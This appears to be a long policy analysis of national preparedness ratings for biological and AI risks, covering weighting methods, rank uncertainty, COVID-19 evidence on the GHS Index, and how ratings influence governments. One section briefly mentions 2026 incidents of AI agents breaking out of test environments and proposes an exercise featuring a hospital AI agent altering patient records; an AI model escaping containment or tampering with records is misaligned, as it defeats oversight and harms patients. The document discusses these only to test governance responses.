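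A geometric mean also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but the lower the weak score, the more strength it takes to offset each further point lost. A country with 80 on biology and 20 on AI has an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 40, while a country with 50 on each gets 50 by either method.

The geometric mean also gives governments a better reason to work on their weakest area. If a country that scores 80 on biology and 20 on AI raises its AI score by 10 points, its arithmetic mean goes up by 5 and its geometric mean by 9. If it raises its biology score by 10 points instead, the arithmetic mean still goes up by 5, but the geometric mean goes up by only 2.4.

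The geometric mean handles zeros badly. A country with 80 on biology and 0 on AI would get a total of 0, the same as a country with 0 on both. Zeros are common in new fields such as oversight of dual-use research. When Adeleke and colleagues tested a geometric mean, they added 50 to each score first and subtracted 50 at the end. This raises the total for scores of 80 and 20 from 40 to about 45, so the size of the penalty for uneven scores depends on an arbitrary number.

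Publishing separate scores for biology and AI seems best, but each score is still an average. A country with unguarded laboratories could still score well on biology because its hospitals are good.

### Who decides the weights

Experts chose the weights for the 2019 GHS Index and gave less weight to health systems and the risk environment, both of which turned out to matter a great deal during COVID-19. In 2021 the team switched to equal weights of 16.7% for all six categories, and it kept them for Africa in 2026. The team reasoned that an index should treat all factors alike when nobody knows for certain which matter most. Users who disagree can enter their own weights in the index's spreadsheet.

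Giving every category equal weight is itself a judgement, and a questionable one. The GHS Index team says equal weights involve no subjective judgement, though it acknowledges that they treat all the categories as equally significant. According to the OECD handbook, "weights are essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them.

Cheng and colleagues criticise the GHS Index and SPAR for using equal weights, which don't reflect how much each capacity contributes to preparedness. But the evidence they cite is too weak to support any particular set of unequal weights. Detection and reporting mattered most in one study, while emergency planning stood out in another. The second study also looked at what drives a country's GHS score rather than what stops an epidemic.

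Equal weights for categories can also produce unequal weights for the indicators inside them. The risk environment category has five indicators and prevention has seven. If indicators count equally within each category, a risk environment indicator such as infrastructure makes up 3.3% of the total score, and a prevention indicator such as biosecurity makes up 2.4%. When the team added a climate indicator to prevention, the weight of biosecurity fell from 2.8% to 2.4%, though nobody had decided that it mattered less.

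The Global Index on Responsible AI gives a country's share of electricity from low-carbon sources, such as hydroelectric dams, the same weight as its policy on AI safety and security. The index's five subject areas count equally. Within each, government policy gets 60% of the weight, civil society 10% and wider conditions 30%. Policy on AI safety and security is one of four policy indicators in its area, so it makes up 3% of the total. Low-carbon electricity is one of two indicators of wider conditions in another area, so it also makes up 3%.

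For the first edition of that index, members of the core team each divided 100 points among its parts. The OECD handbook calls this method transparent but recommends it for no more than 10 to 12 indicators. It also warns that experts may give more points to what seems urgent than to what is important. The method would suit a yearly list of about a dozen biological indicators, provided the panel included people from many countries.

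Adeleke and colleagues keep civil society at 10% partly because the data on it are patchy. That is understandable, but the handbook cautions that giving less weight to patchy data favours whatever is easy to measure. In a risk rating, this would shift weight from laboratory security to vaccination.

Overlapping indicators can also distort the weights. If two indicators nearly always rise and fall together, whatever they both measure may count twice. But raters shouldn't automatically drop one. For example, countries may often pass biosafety and biosecurity laws together, but biosafety laws deal with accidents and biosecurity laws deal with theft.

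A rating body should publish its weights, and the reasons for them, before researchers collect the evidence. Otherwise, somebody could adjust the weights after seeing which countries would score highest.

### When the questions change

Raters will have to revise some questions, especially on AI, and a country's score may then change because of the new wording. The GHS Index team handles this by rescoring earlier years. For most new questions, its researchers used only sources already available in the year they were scoring.

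The team changed or added 38 questions in 2023, 16 of them new, and made more changes in 2025 after consulting experts from across Africa. Twelve of the changes came after research had started, and the team couldn't afford to rescore those questions in the normal way. One of the 12 was to a question about response plans, where the top score used to be 2 but in 2026 a country could get 3 if its plan had funding. To compare the years, the team treats 2 and 3 as the same, so a country that funded an existing plan shows no progress on that question.

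Rescoring also doesn't correct for evidence that researchers missed the first time. South Africa's biosecurity score still jumps in the rescored results, even though the increase seems to come mostly from older laws.

WHO doesn't try to make old and new questionnaires match. SPAR's first edition had 11 fewer indicators than the current one, and WHO advises caution in comparing scores across them. The warning is honest, but readers still can't tell how much of a change in a country's score is real and how much comes from the change in questionnaire.

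China's rise past the United States in the AGILE Index could also be partly due to changes in the method, because Zeng and colleagues added four indicators and more than 20 data sources between the two editions.

A yearly rating could keep its questions fixed for three or four years at a time. When the questions change, researchers would score every country on both the old and new versions that year and publish both results. That year would cost more, but readers could see how much the new questions changed each country's score.

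### Tiers, penalties and minimums

A rating doesn't have to produce a total. The World Internet Conference (WIC) assigns its tiers by checking conditions from the top down. The conditions for laws and policies look like this:

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A general AI law, duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical principles, and a penalty or ban on a specific product |
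| A | At least one AI law, bill or binding rule, and at least one investigation, penalty or ban |
| B | At least one AI law, bill or binding rule |
| C | A national strategy and ethical principles |
| D | Less than tier C |

No number of strategies can lift a government to tier B, whereas with an average, several weak documents can add up to a good score. But tiers also hide a lot of progress. A country with one narrow rule for banks and a country with a comprehensive AI law both get a B if neither has taken action against a product. WIC also shows each country's 22 tiers side by side, so anyone can count the S grades and rank the countries, even though WIC asks readers not to.

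Zeng and colleagues use tiers differently in the AGILE Index. They first calculate a total for each country, then group countries into those above 60, between 50 and 60, and below 50. These tiers are easier to read than scores, but they depend on the same choices about weights and put countries with 59 and 61 in different groups.

Another option is to lower a country's score for serious misconduct. The Global Index on Responsible AI multiplies a country's total by 0.96 if there is evidence that its government uses one unacceptable AI system, by 0.93 for two, by 0.91 for three and by 0.90 for four or more.

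Adeleke and colleagues want to keep good scores elsewhere from fully cancelling out such misuse. But the penalty is small, and each additional system lowers the score by less than the one before. A government with a total of 70 and four unacceptable systems ends up with 63, still ahead of a government with 60 and none, and a fifth system brings no further deduction. The best argument for a mild penalty is that journalists and courts uncover more misuse in open societies, so a severe one could penalize those societies for their openness.

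For the worst dangers, a minimum threshold is better than a penalty. A country that fails it can't receive the top grade, whatever its other scores. SPAR's levels already work this way within each indicator. A risk rating could apply the same idea to the whole result, with a few minimums such as these:

- a current record of the facilities that hold especially dangerous pathogens;
- laws on biosafety and biosecurity, with an agency that enforces them;
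- an authority with legal power to suspend a dangerous AI system;
- in countries where companies build frontier AI, a compulsory safety assessment before release.

This would change some results considerably. South Africa, which has Africa's highest overall score, would fail the first minimum, and at most eight African countries would pass it. The test identifies a specific gap that a government can close, which an overall average doesn't, although critics could say that a test nearly every country fails gives little information.

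Minimums make mistakes more serious, because a country could lose its top grade if researchers overlook one law. The rating body should therefore use minimums only where the evidence is clear, and should never fail a country over a "not found" result before its government has had a chance to respond. It should also leave the underlying score unchanged and print the failed minimum beside it.

### How firm a rank is

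Since nobody knows the right weights, raters can try many sets. A computer draws weights at random within chosen limits, adjusts them to sum to 1, and calculates every country's total and rank. It repeats this thousands of times. The OECD handbook describes a similar test with 10,000 repetitions. The spread of a country's ranks shows how much its position depends on the weights.

Adding a country C, with 80 on biology and 20 on AI, to the earlier example gives the following results when the weight on biology varies between 40% and 60%:

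| Country | Total with equal weights | Range of totals | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70 and 40) | 55 | 52 to 58 | 1 to 2 |
| B (50 and 58) | 54 | 53.2 to 54.8 | 1 to 3 |
| C (80 and 20) | 50 | 44 to 56 | 2 to 3 |

If every weight in that range is equally likely, A comes first in about 63% of draws and B in about 37%. B's total hardly changes because its two scores are similar, but B can still rank anywhere from first to last because the other totals change.

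The choice of weights also affects rankings in real indices. The OECD handbook applies five weighting methods to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland comes first under all five, but Norway ranks from 5th to 16th depending on the method.

In a much larger test, Adeleke and colleagues ranked 135 countries in 47 ways, varying the scale, the weights and the method of combining scores. In the versions closest to their own method, about a third of countries moved by more than 10 places. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable.

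| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

China's published rank is near the top of its range and South Africa's is near the bottom. One likely reason is that some of the alternative methods give civil society more weight. The index's South African publisher evidently didn't choose a method that favoured its home country.

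These ranges are probably too narrow. They leave out each country's highest and lowest ranks, and they come from 15 versions of the index that all use an arithmetic mean, even though switching to a geometric mean changed the results most. Adeleke and colleagues argue that this narrower set of versions is easier to interpret and closer to their own method. Using that set is reasonable for describing their index, but it doesn't test their assumption that a country's strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

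Missing data add more uncertainty. Adeleke and colleagues usually fill a gap with the average for countries of similar income in the same region. Palestine lacked 8 of the 15 figures from other organisations, and its rank moved by 10 or more places when the gaps counted as zero instead. Leaving a gap empty also affects the total, because the country's other scores then count for more. A yearly rating should show which figures are estimates and give no total to a country with too many of them.

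Random weights also can't reveal errors in the evidence. To estimate how common those errors are, a second team could score a sample of countries without seeing the first team's answers. If the teams disagreed on 5% of answers, the computer could change 5% of answers at random in each draw, as well as varying the weights.

### What to print each year

A single total with a decimal point suggests far more precision than these methods can give. A responsible yearly rating would instead print something like this for each country (the figures are invented):

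| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Biology score | 70, with a range of 65 to 74 |
| AI score | 40, with a range of 33 to 46 |
| Minimums not met | No authority can suspend a dangerous AI system |
| Change in the AI score since last year | Up 6: 4 from a new law and 2 from older evidence that researchers had missed |
| Untested | Response to a serious AI incident |
| Estimated figures | 1 of 12 for biology, none for AI |

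The page should also show the result for every indicator, because a high total can hide a low score. In the OECD handbook's technology index, Finland comes first with 74 out of 100 but scores only 19 on patents.

Journalists will sort the countries by score whatever the rating body says, so the body should publish a range of ranks for each country, such as "30th to 45th", and never a single rank. It also shouldn't describe a country as improving if the change in its score is smaller than the uncertainty. Health systems change slowly, so in most years the biology entry for many countries should be "no clear change".

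The rating body should release the full data with a spreadsheet in which anyone can change the weights, as the GHS Index team does. A government that dislikes its score could then look for weights that improve it, but it would have to explain publicly why, for example, laboratory security should count for less.

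## Whether the scores predict how countries perform

COVID-19 was the first large test of national preparedness scores. The first GHS Index came out in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic began, so researchers could compare its scores with outcomes that were unknown when the scores were set. Some studies found that countries with high scores did worse, while others found that they did better, largely depending on how each study measured harm. Together, the studies suggest that the scores provide some information about how a country will fare, but much of that information is about how rich and well governed the country is.

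### The first studies

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 OECD countries as of 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. Countries that ranked higher on the index tended to perform worse (a rank correlation of −0.41). New Zealand, joint 35th in the world on the index, performed best. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands, second and third on the index, came 35th and 36th of the 36 countries.

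The recovery figures were unreliable. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which is impossible, and the Dutch and British rates were below 1%, almost certainly because of how those two countries kept records. But they also ranked 31st and 33rd on deaths per million, so unreliable recovery data can't explain the whole result.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, first tested whether GHS Index and JEE scores predicted how many days passed between 31 December 2019 and a country's first confirmed case. They used the 26 countries that had reported a case by 20 February 2020. The number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China explained 33% of the variation, or about 63% when they left out Nepal, an outlier. Adding the preparedness scores explained very little more.

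The share of the population aged 65 or over was the strongest predictor of deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. Neither score was a significant predictor.

The detection test was weakened because nobody knew when the virus had arrived in each country. The main calculation also left out countries that had cases but missed them all, which are the countries where poor detection would matter most.

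### Why the early results were misleading

The early studies mostly relied on reported COVID deaths, and rich countries report a much larger share of their deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with about 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. A country with good laboratories and death records scores well on the index, but its epidemic also looks worse because it counts more of its deaths.

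Researchers can avoid this problem by using excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They also need to adjust for age, because COVID was much more dangerous to old people and rich countries have older populations. The following example compares two countries of equal size. All the figures are invented except the reporting rates of 75% and 9%.

| Measure | High-scoring, older country | Low-scoring, younger country | Which looks worse |
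|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 7,500 | 720 | High-scoring, by far |
| All deaths, including uncounted ones | 10,000 | 8,000 | High-scoring, slightly |
| Deaths expected for a population of that age | 12,500 | 4,000 | Not a measure of performance |
| All deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 | Low-scoring |

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) found a weak correlation of 0.11 between countries' GHS scores and their excess death rates, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths. After adjustment for age, the correlation became −0.39, so higher scores went with fewer deaths.

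The relationship between scores and death rates also depends on when it is measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in major EU countries and the UK, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). One likely reason is that the virus reached some countries earlier than others. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the early pattern to earlier epidemics, older populations and misclassified deaths.

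Rich countries' earlier access to vaccines may partly explain why high scorers did better later in the pandemic, but high scorers also had lower death rates before vaccines were widespread. Ledesma and colleagues (2024) studied that earlier period, adjusting for undercounting, age and income. They found that a 10% higher GHS score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower in the first 100 days after a country's first case and about 10% lower over 300 days, though the 300-day result was borderline.

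### Why the later studies still disagree

Correcting for age and undercounting didn't settle whether the scores predict how countries perform. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a Lancet study of 177 countries up to September 2021, found that neither the GHS Index nor the JEE, nor any of their components, was associated with infections per person or with the share of infected people who died. The study adjusted infections for season, altitude, population density, income and likely past exposure to related viruses, and adjusted the death share for age, body weight, smoking and other factors.

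Trust predicted infections better than the scores did. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, though not a lower death rate among the infected. If the link is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. But it is far from certain that the link is causal, since trusting societies also tend to have less corruption and inequality. About 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

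A 2023 study of 183 countries by Ledesma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the index. They divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the US rate. After adjusting for income, they found that each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, a meaningful difference given the world average of 1.79.

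Both studies used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a US research institute. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly the same results with the 2019 scores as with the 2021 ones, so the edition of the index doesn't explain the disagreement. But the studies looked at different outcomes and treated income differently. Bollyky and colleagues removed the influence of income from the outcomes before testing the scores. Since scores also rise with income, this could have hidden part of a real link between scores and outcomes.

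The 2023 result also depends on which excess death estimates are used. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those from WHO or *The Economist*, the link with the overall score disappeared. They point out that those estimates rely more on reported COVID deaths, which could bring back the undercounting problem. But where records are poor, IHME also has to model deaths, partly from other national characteristics. If those characteristics resemble what the index measures, IHME's estimates could create some of the link. Several of the study's researchers also work on the index, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

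The newest study uses only countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the modelling. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024 with each country's earlier trend. Countries with higher GHS scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer significant in most years. This suggests the index mainly separates richer countries from poorer ones, although splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest link hard to detect. The sample also leaves out most poor countries.

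| Study | Countries and period | Outcome | Main adjustments | Result for countries with higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey and colleagues | 36, to May 2020 | Cases, deaths, tests and recoveries | Population size | Worse performance |
| Haider and colleagues | 26 for detection, more for deaths, to July 2020 | Days to first case, reported deaths | Travel from China, age | Little or no difference |
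| Bollyky and colleagues | 177, to September 2021 | Infections, deaths per infection | Undercounting, age, income and others | No difference |
| Ledesma and colleagues, 2023 | 183, 2020–2021 | Excess deaths | Age, income | Fewer deaths, but only with IHME estimates |
| Jang and colleagues | 59, 2020–2024 | Excess deaths | Level of economic development | Fewer deaths at first, mostly no clear difference among similar economies |

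SPAR has had less attention. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which both SPAR and GHS scores became less correlated with COVID outcomes over time, as behaviour and public trust became more important.

The most consistent result is that, of the GHS Index's six categories, risk environment best predicts how countries perform. In the 2023 study it had the strongest correlation with deaths (−0.59) and was the only category whose correlation held with all three sets of death estimates. Jang and colleagues also found it to be the strongest predictor, followed by early detection. This is a drawback for a short yearly set of biological indicators, which would leave most of this category to the occasional full assessment.

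### The United States

The United States came first in the 2019 index with 83.5 out of 100 and scored 98.2 on early detection and reporting. By mid-May 2020, it ranked 32nd of the 36 countries in Abbey and colleagues' comparison.

The US record looks somewhat better when deaths are measured more accurately. *The Economist*'s estimates, cited in *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, show more excess deaths per million in Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India than in the US. But the US still did badly for a rich country, coming 41st when Ledesma and colleagues ranked 57 high-income countries from lowest to highest age-adjusted excess mortality. Undercounting in other countries is a much less plausible explanation for that result, because most rich countries record most of their deaths.

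The US ranked only 30th of those 57 countries on risk environment, which would have been a better guide to how it performed than its overall score. Ledesma and colleagues blame the poor US response on states' conflicting strategies, early rules that delayed the use of diagnostic tests, and mixed messages to the public. They contrast the US with Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, which acted quickly and had some of the lowest death ratios. Those three countries are also islands, so they could control their borders more easily than most.

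Testing is the hardest part of the US response to reconcile with its score. The US had excellent laboratories, yet by mid-May 2020 it ranked 22nd of 36 countries for tests per person. It's debatable whether a country has the capacity to detect an outbreak if its own rules stop its laboratories from testing. A rater who counted laboratories would conclude that it does, but one who estimated how many tests the country could run within two weeks of a new virus appearing might well disagree.

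### Capacity and its use

The GHS Index team defends the index by saying that it measures what a country is able to do, and can't predict whether leaders will use that ability or whether the public will trust them. Despite their unfavourable results, Bollyky and colleagues similarly note that the GHS Index and the JEE exist to find gaps, and that WHO didn't design the JEE to compare countries.

This defence is reasonable up to a point, because a country can have the capacity to respond and fail to use it. COVID was also only one event, and it provides little evidence about whether the questions on laboratory security or dual-use research are good ones.

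If some governments use their capacity well and others waste it, capacity should still be linked to results, but more weakly. The link would disappear only if high-scoring countries had used their capacity unusually badly or if something else hid the link. The index also measures more than capacity. Its risk environment category includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government, which affect how well a country uses its capacity.

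The index's promoters also use the defence inconsistently. A summary on the GHS Index website says that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 is much weaker than that suggests, because the scores account for only about 15% of the variation. If the team cites good results to support the index, it should also count bad ones against it.

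For the defence to be more than an excuse, there has to be some result that would count against the index. Several could:

- A government tries to use a capacity it got full credit for and finds that it doesn't work.
- Countries with higher detection scores are no faster at finding outbreaks than equally exposed countries with lower scores.
- Among countries with similar income, age and trust in government, higher scores make no difference across several different outbreaks.
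- Countries whose scores rise because of real reforms perform no better afterwards.

The US testing delays are at least partial evidence of the first, and Haider and colleagues' detection results point weakly towards the second. Jang and colleagues' findings bear on the third, but only for one pandemic. On the fourth, Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025) give the index some support in *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*. They compared changes over time within 191 countries, so that constant differences between countries cancelled out, and concluded that progress on health security had made health systems more resilient.

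The JEE may also be more useful for familiar diseases than for a pandemic. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier studies linked higher JEE scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases.

A rating body should therefore test whether individual questions, as well as total scores, predict how countries perform. In the 2021 edition, the GHS Index team added questions on trust in health advice. In the 2023 study, after adjustment for income, deaths were linked to general confidence in government but not to trust in the government's health advice. The emergency exercises indicator had no clear link with deaths either. It may still measure something useful, but a country shouldn't get much credit just for having held an exercise.

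### How to test an AI rating

AI ratings have no outcome data comparable to pandemic deaths, so raters would have to rely on smaller tests. The COVID studies show several mistakes to avoid.

Researchers could start with the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, and check whether governments with higher scores noticed sooner, contained the damage faster and warned others. But such a study could easily be circular, because the World Internet Conference assessment already gives credit for responses to incidents since 2024. Countries that handled them visibly would have higher tiers partly for that reason. Only incidents after the end of August 2026, when the assessment's evidence stops, would allow a clean test.

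The sample would also be small. With 24 countries, a correlation has to be about 0.40 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, and a link as strong as the one in the 2023 COVID study would fall just short of that. A null result would be weak evidence against a link, so researchers should wait for several incidents or a larger assessment before drawing conclusions.

The number of reported incidents wouldn't be a good measure of how countries perform either, because better reporting raises the count, just as good death records made some countries' epidemics look worse.

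The time a country takes to detect and respond to a threat is probably a better measure. Haider and colleagues' design would suit a fault in an AI system that many countries use. Each country would face the same fault, and researchers could record how long its government took to notice it, restrict the system and warn the public. They would need to adjust for how widely each country used the system, as Haider and colleagues did for travel from China. They should also include countries that never noticed the fault, recorded as "not yet detected", because leaving them out would remove the worst performers from the analysis.

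The rating body could create some of this evidence itself. With governments' consent, it could send a harmless test report to each national AI incident channel at an unannounced time and record how long someone with authority took to act on it. This would be inexpensive and could cover every country each year. But it would test only the first step of a response, and officials who answer promptly may still be unable to fix the problem.

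Simulation exercises can test more. Several governments could face the same scenario in the same month, such as a hospital AI agent that has started altering patient records. Observers from other countries would time how long officials took to identify the cause, find someone with the legal power to suspend the agent, and warn their foreign counterparts. If countries in the top tiers for emergency response did no better than those in the lower tiers over two or three rounds, the rating body should rewrite that indicator.

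Exercises have their own problems. Officials can prepare if they know the date, though starting the exercise on an unannounced day within an agreed month would help. Scenarios can only test dangers their writers have thought of, and basing them on real near misses would help somewhat.

Reviews after real incidents are the best check on whether an exercise resembles reality. The reviewers shouldn't know the country's score, because it might lead them to excuse a highly rated government or look harder for faults in a low-rated one. For each failure, they should say whether the capacity was missing, present but unusable, or usable but unused. In the first two cases, if the country had received full credit for the capacity, its score was wrong. Only in the third case can the rating be defended on the grounds that it measures capacity and not its use.

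For both biology and AI, the rating body should publish its predictions along with the scores. It might predict that countries with a tested AI emergency plan will contain an incident faster than countries of similar income without one. It should also say in advance which outcome it will measure and how it will adjust for exposure. Otherwise, researchers could choose among several reasonable methods after seeing the results, and the COVID studies show how much that choice can matter.

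## Whether published ratings change what governments do

A rating can change what a government does even if it predicts nothing, because officials respond to what outsiders measure and publish. Research on four international ratings suggests that governments pass laws and change procedures to improve their scores. There is much less evidence that the underlying problems shrink as a result.

### How a rating puts pressure on a government

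*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) describes three kinds of pressure that ratings put on governments. Domestic pressure comes from voters, campaigners or opposition politicians who use a bad score against the government. After the United States gave Honduras a middling grade for its work against human trafficking in 2004, a Honduran newspaper called on the government to do better. Professional pressure arises because a minister whose field scores badly loses face among colleagues at home and abroad. The third kind comes from investors, banks and donors, who may treat the country as a greater risk.

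Officials can also use a bad score to push for changes they want. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons note in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that leaders can use outside criticism to overcome opponents of reform. Similarly, a biosafety agency could cite a low score when asking its finance ministry for more inspectors.

Many ratings have little effect. Kelley and Simmons argue that it matters who issues them, so a competitiveness index from Switzerland has more influence than the same index from Russia would. They also expect more pressure from ratings that compare countries and draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

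### Grades for fighting human trafficking

The US State Department has graded other countries on human trafficking every year since 2001. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 is the worst. In 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3. For the years 2000 to 2011, Kelley and Simmons recorded when countries fully outlawed trafficking. In any given year, a country in the report was about 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as a country outside it.

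| Grade | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year, compared with countries outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The Tier 2 result is hard to distinguish from no effect, so the line between Tier 2 and the watch list seems to matter a great deal. Falling below that line for the first time roughly doubled a country's likelihood of passing a law by the third year.

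The State Department didn't choose which countries to include at random. In the early years it left out those with little information or few known cases, and countries with a worse problem might have passed laws anyway. But Kelley and Simmons found that the estimated size of the problem didn't predict which countries passed laws. US aid by itself also had little effect.

This is probably the most encouraging evidence for a biological and AI rating, since countries could meet many of its indicators by passing a law. However, the grades came from a superpower that can cut aid to countries with poor marks, even if it rarely does. The study also measured laws rather than the number of victims.

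### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business ratings scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a company could, for example, register or get a building permit. The Bank began publishing data in the early 2000s and, from 2006, ranked every country it covered. Its *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* reports that coverage eventually grew to 190 countries.

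More than 50 governments set up committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that those countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year from 2007 to 2014, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They also climbed about twice as many places per reform, which suggests that they chose reforms that would raise their ranking. The committees may not have caused the extra reforms, though, because governments that were already keen to reform were presumably more likely to set one up.

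To isolate the effect of the ranking, Doshi and colleagues tested whether starting a business in 134 countries became easier at a faster rate after 2006. All four measures did improve faster. But once they accounted for the improvement already under way, they found an effect only on the cost and the number of procedures. Both effects were small and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

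They also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals, who read the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging economy. One group was also told that the economy ranked 30th on Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. The professionals then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing.

| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
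| Ranked 30th, against ranked 130th | 1.13 |
| No rank, against ranked 130th | 0.98 |
| Ranked 30th, against no rank | 0.15, not significant |

In the experiment, a bad rank hurt a country much more than a good rank helped. Real investors have far more information than the experiment provided, so it shows only that a rank can affect their judgement.

A ranking can become an issue in domestic politics, as one did in India. Narendra Modi blamed the previous government for the country's poor rank, promised to raise it from 130th to 50th and later aimed for 30th. His government cut the time to register a company from 27 days to one. It also ranked India's states against each other, and his finance minister used a low rank to attack the leader of Bihar before an election. India later climbed 30 places in one year.

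Business groups had reason to support the reforms that Doing Business rewarded, because those reforms made life easier for companies. An AI rating would lack this advantage. To score well on many of its indicators, governments would have to impose new duties on some of the world's richest companies, which could lobby against those duties.

### How the FATF grades and lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It is a small body, with 65 people according to Lawfare, and it can't fine a country or stop a payment. Its influence comes from a process that Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe in detail:

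1. A team of about five experts reads a country's documents and then visits for around ten working days.
2. The team grades technical compliance (whether the country has the required laws and institutions) separately from effectiveness (whether they work).
3. At least 27 weeks later, FATF members discuss the report and settle its final wording.
4. A country with serious weaknesses normally gets time to fix them. If it doesn't fix enough, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" and monitor its progress against an agreed plan.
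5. The FATF updates its lists three times a year. Countries that fail to cooperate can end up on the "black list".

On 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crime agency told banks to consider the changes when reviewing their procedures. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

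Grey-listing doesn't formally restrict payments, but many banks apply stricter checks to customers in listed countries. A UCLA talk on political scientist Julia Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist* calls this "unofficial market enforcement" and says listed countries face delays and higher costs.

### What listing costs and what it achieves

Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimate that inflows of money fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of listing. Part of the fall came before publication, as banks anticipated the decision. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned.

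Other research on the effects of listing is less clear. Morse estimated that listing cut the money a country's banks owed to foreign lenders by about 14%, but missing data limited the estimate to ten of the 47 listed countries. When other researchers included all 47, the fall was about 2% and not statistically significant. They also found no significant drop in foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks often know more about individual customers than they can learn from a country list, which may explain the weak effect.

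Governments may still act because they believe being listed will harm them. Morse (2019) concludes in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that the FATF's lists significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism.

It is much harder to show that these laws reduce terrorism. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports preliminary results that terrorism was still rising in listed countries three years after listing. Countries with a growing terrorism problem may be more likely to be listed, so this doesn't prove that listing fails. But it is a reason not to treat new laws as proof of greater safety.

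### A rating with no money behind it

The Aid Transparency Index scores aid donors on how much they disclose about their spending. It is a useful comparison because its publisher, the small British charity Publish What You Fund, has no economic power over the donors. In *A Race to the Top?* (2019), Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver used data from 2006 to 2013 to compare donors' transparency before and after they entered the index, and conducted more than 150 interviews.

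"A Race to the Top?" (Honig and Weaver, 2019) found that the Aid Transparency Index influenced some powerful donors, mainly through their own staff. Officials compared themselves with colleagues at other agencies, learned how to publish better data, and came to see openness as part of doing the job well. Public anger and the threat of losing money mattered less.

The professional pride that led aid officials to publish data may be a better model for biosafety and AI than the FATF. Both fields have small professional communities that meet often, and the head of an AI testing institute probably cares what counterparts abroad think of it. However, publishing data is easy, and most aid officials had no strong reason to resist. Professional pride is less likely to get a law passed against the wishes of a powerful industry or a head of government.

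### Reforms made for the score

A government can improve its score without changing much in practice. Doshi and colleagues cite research that compared the Doing Business index with surveys of companies. Companies in some countries that ranked low for building permits got them faster than companies in higher-ranked countries. This mismatch arose because the index mostly measured formal rules. The index also covered only the largest business city in most countries and two cities in the most populous ones, so a government could raise its rank without helping companies elsewhere.

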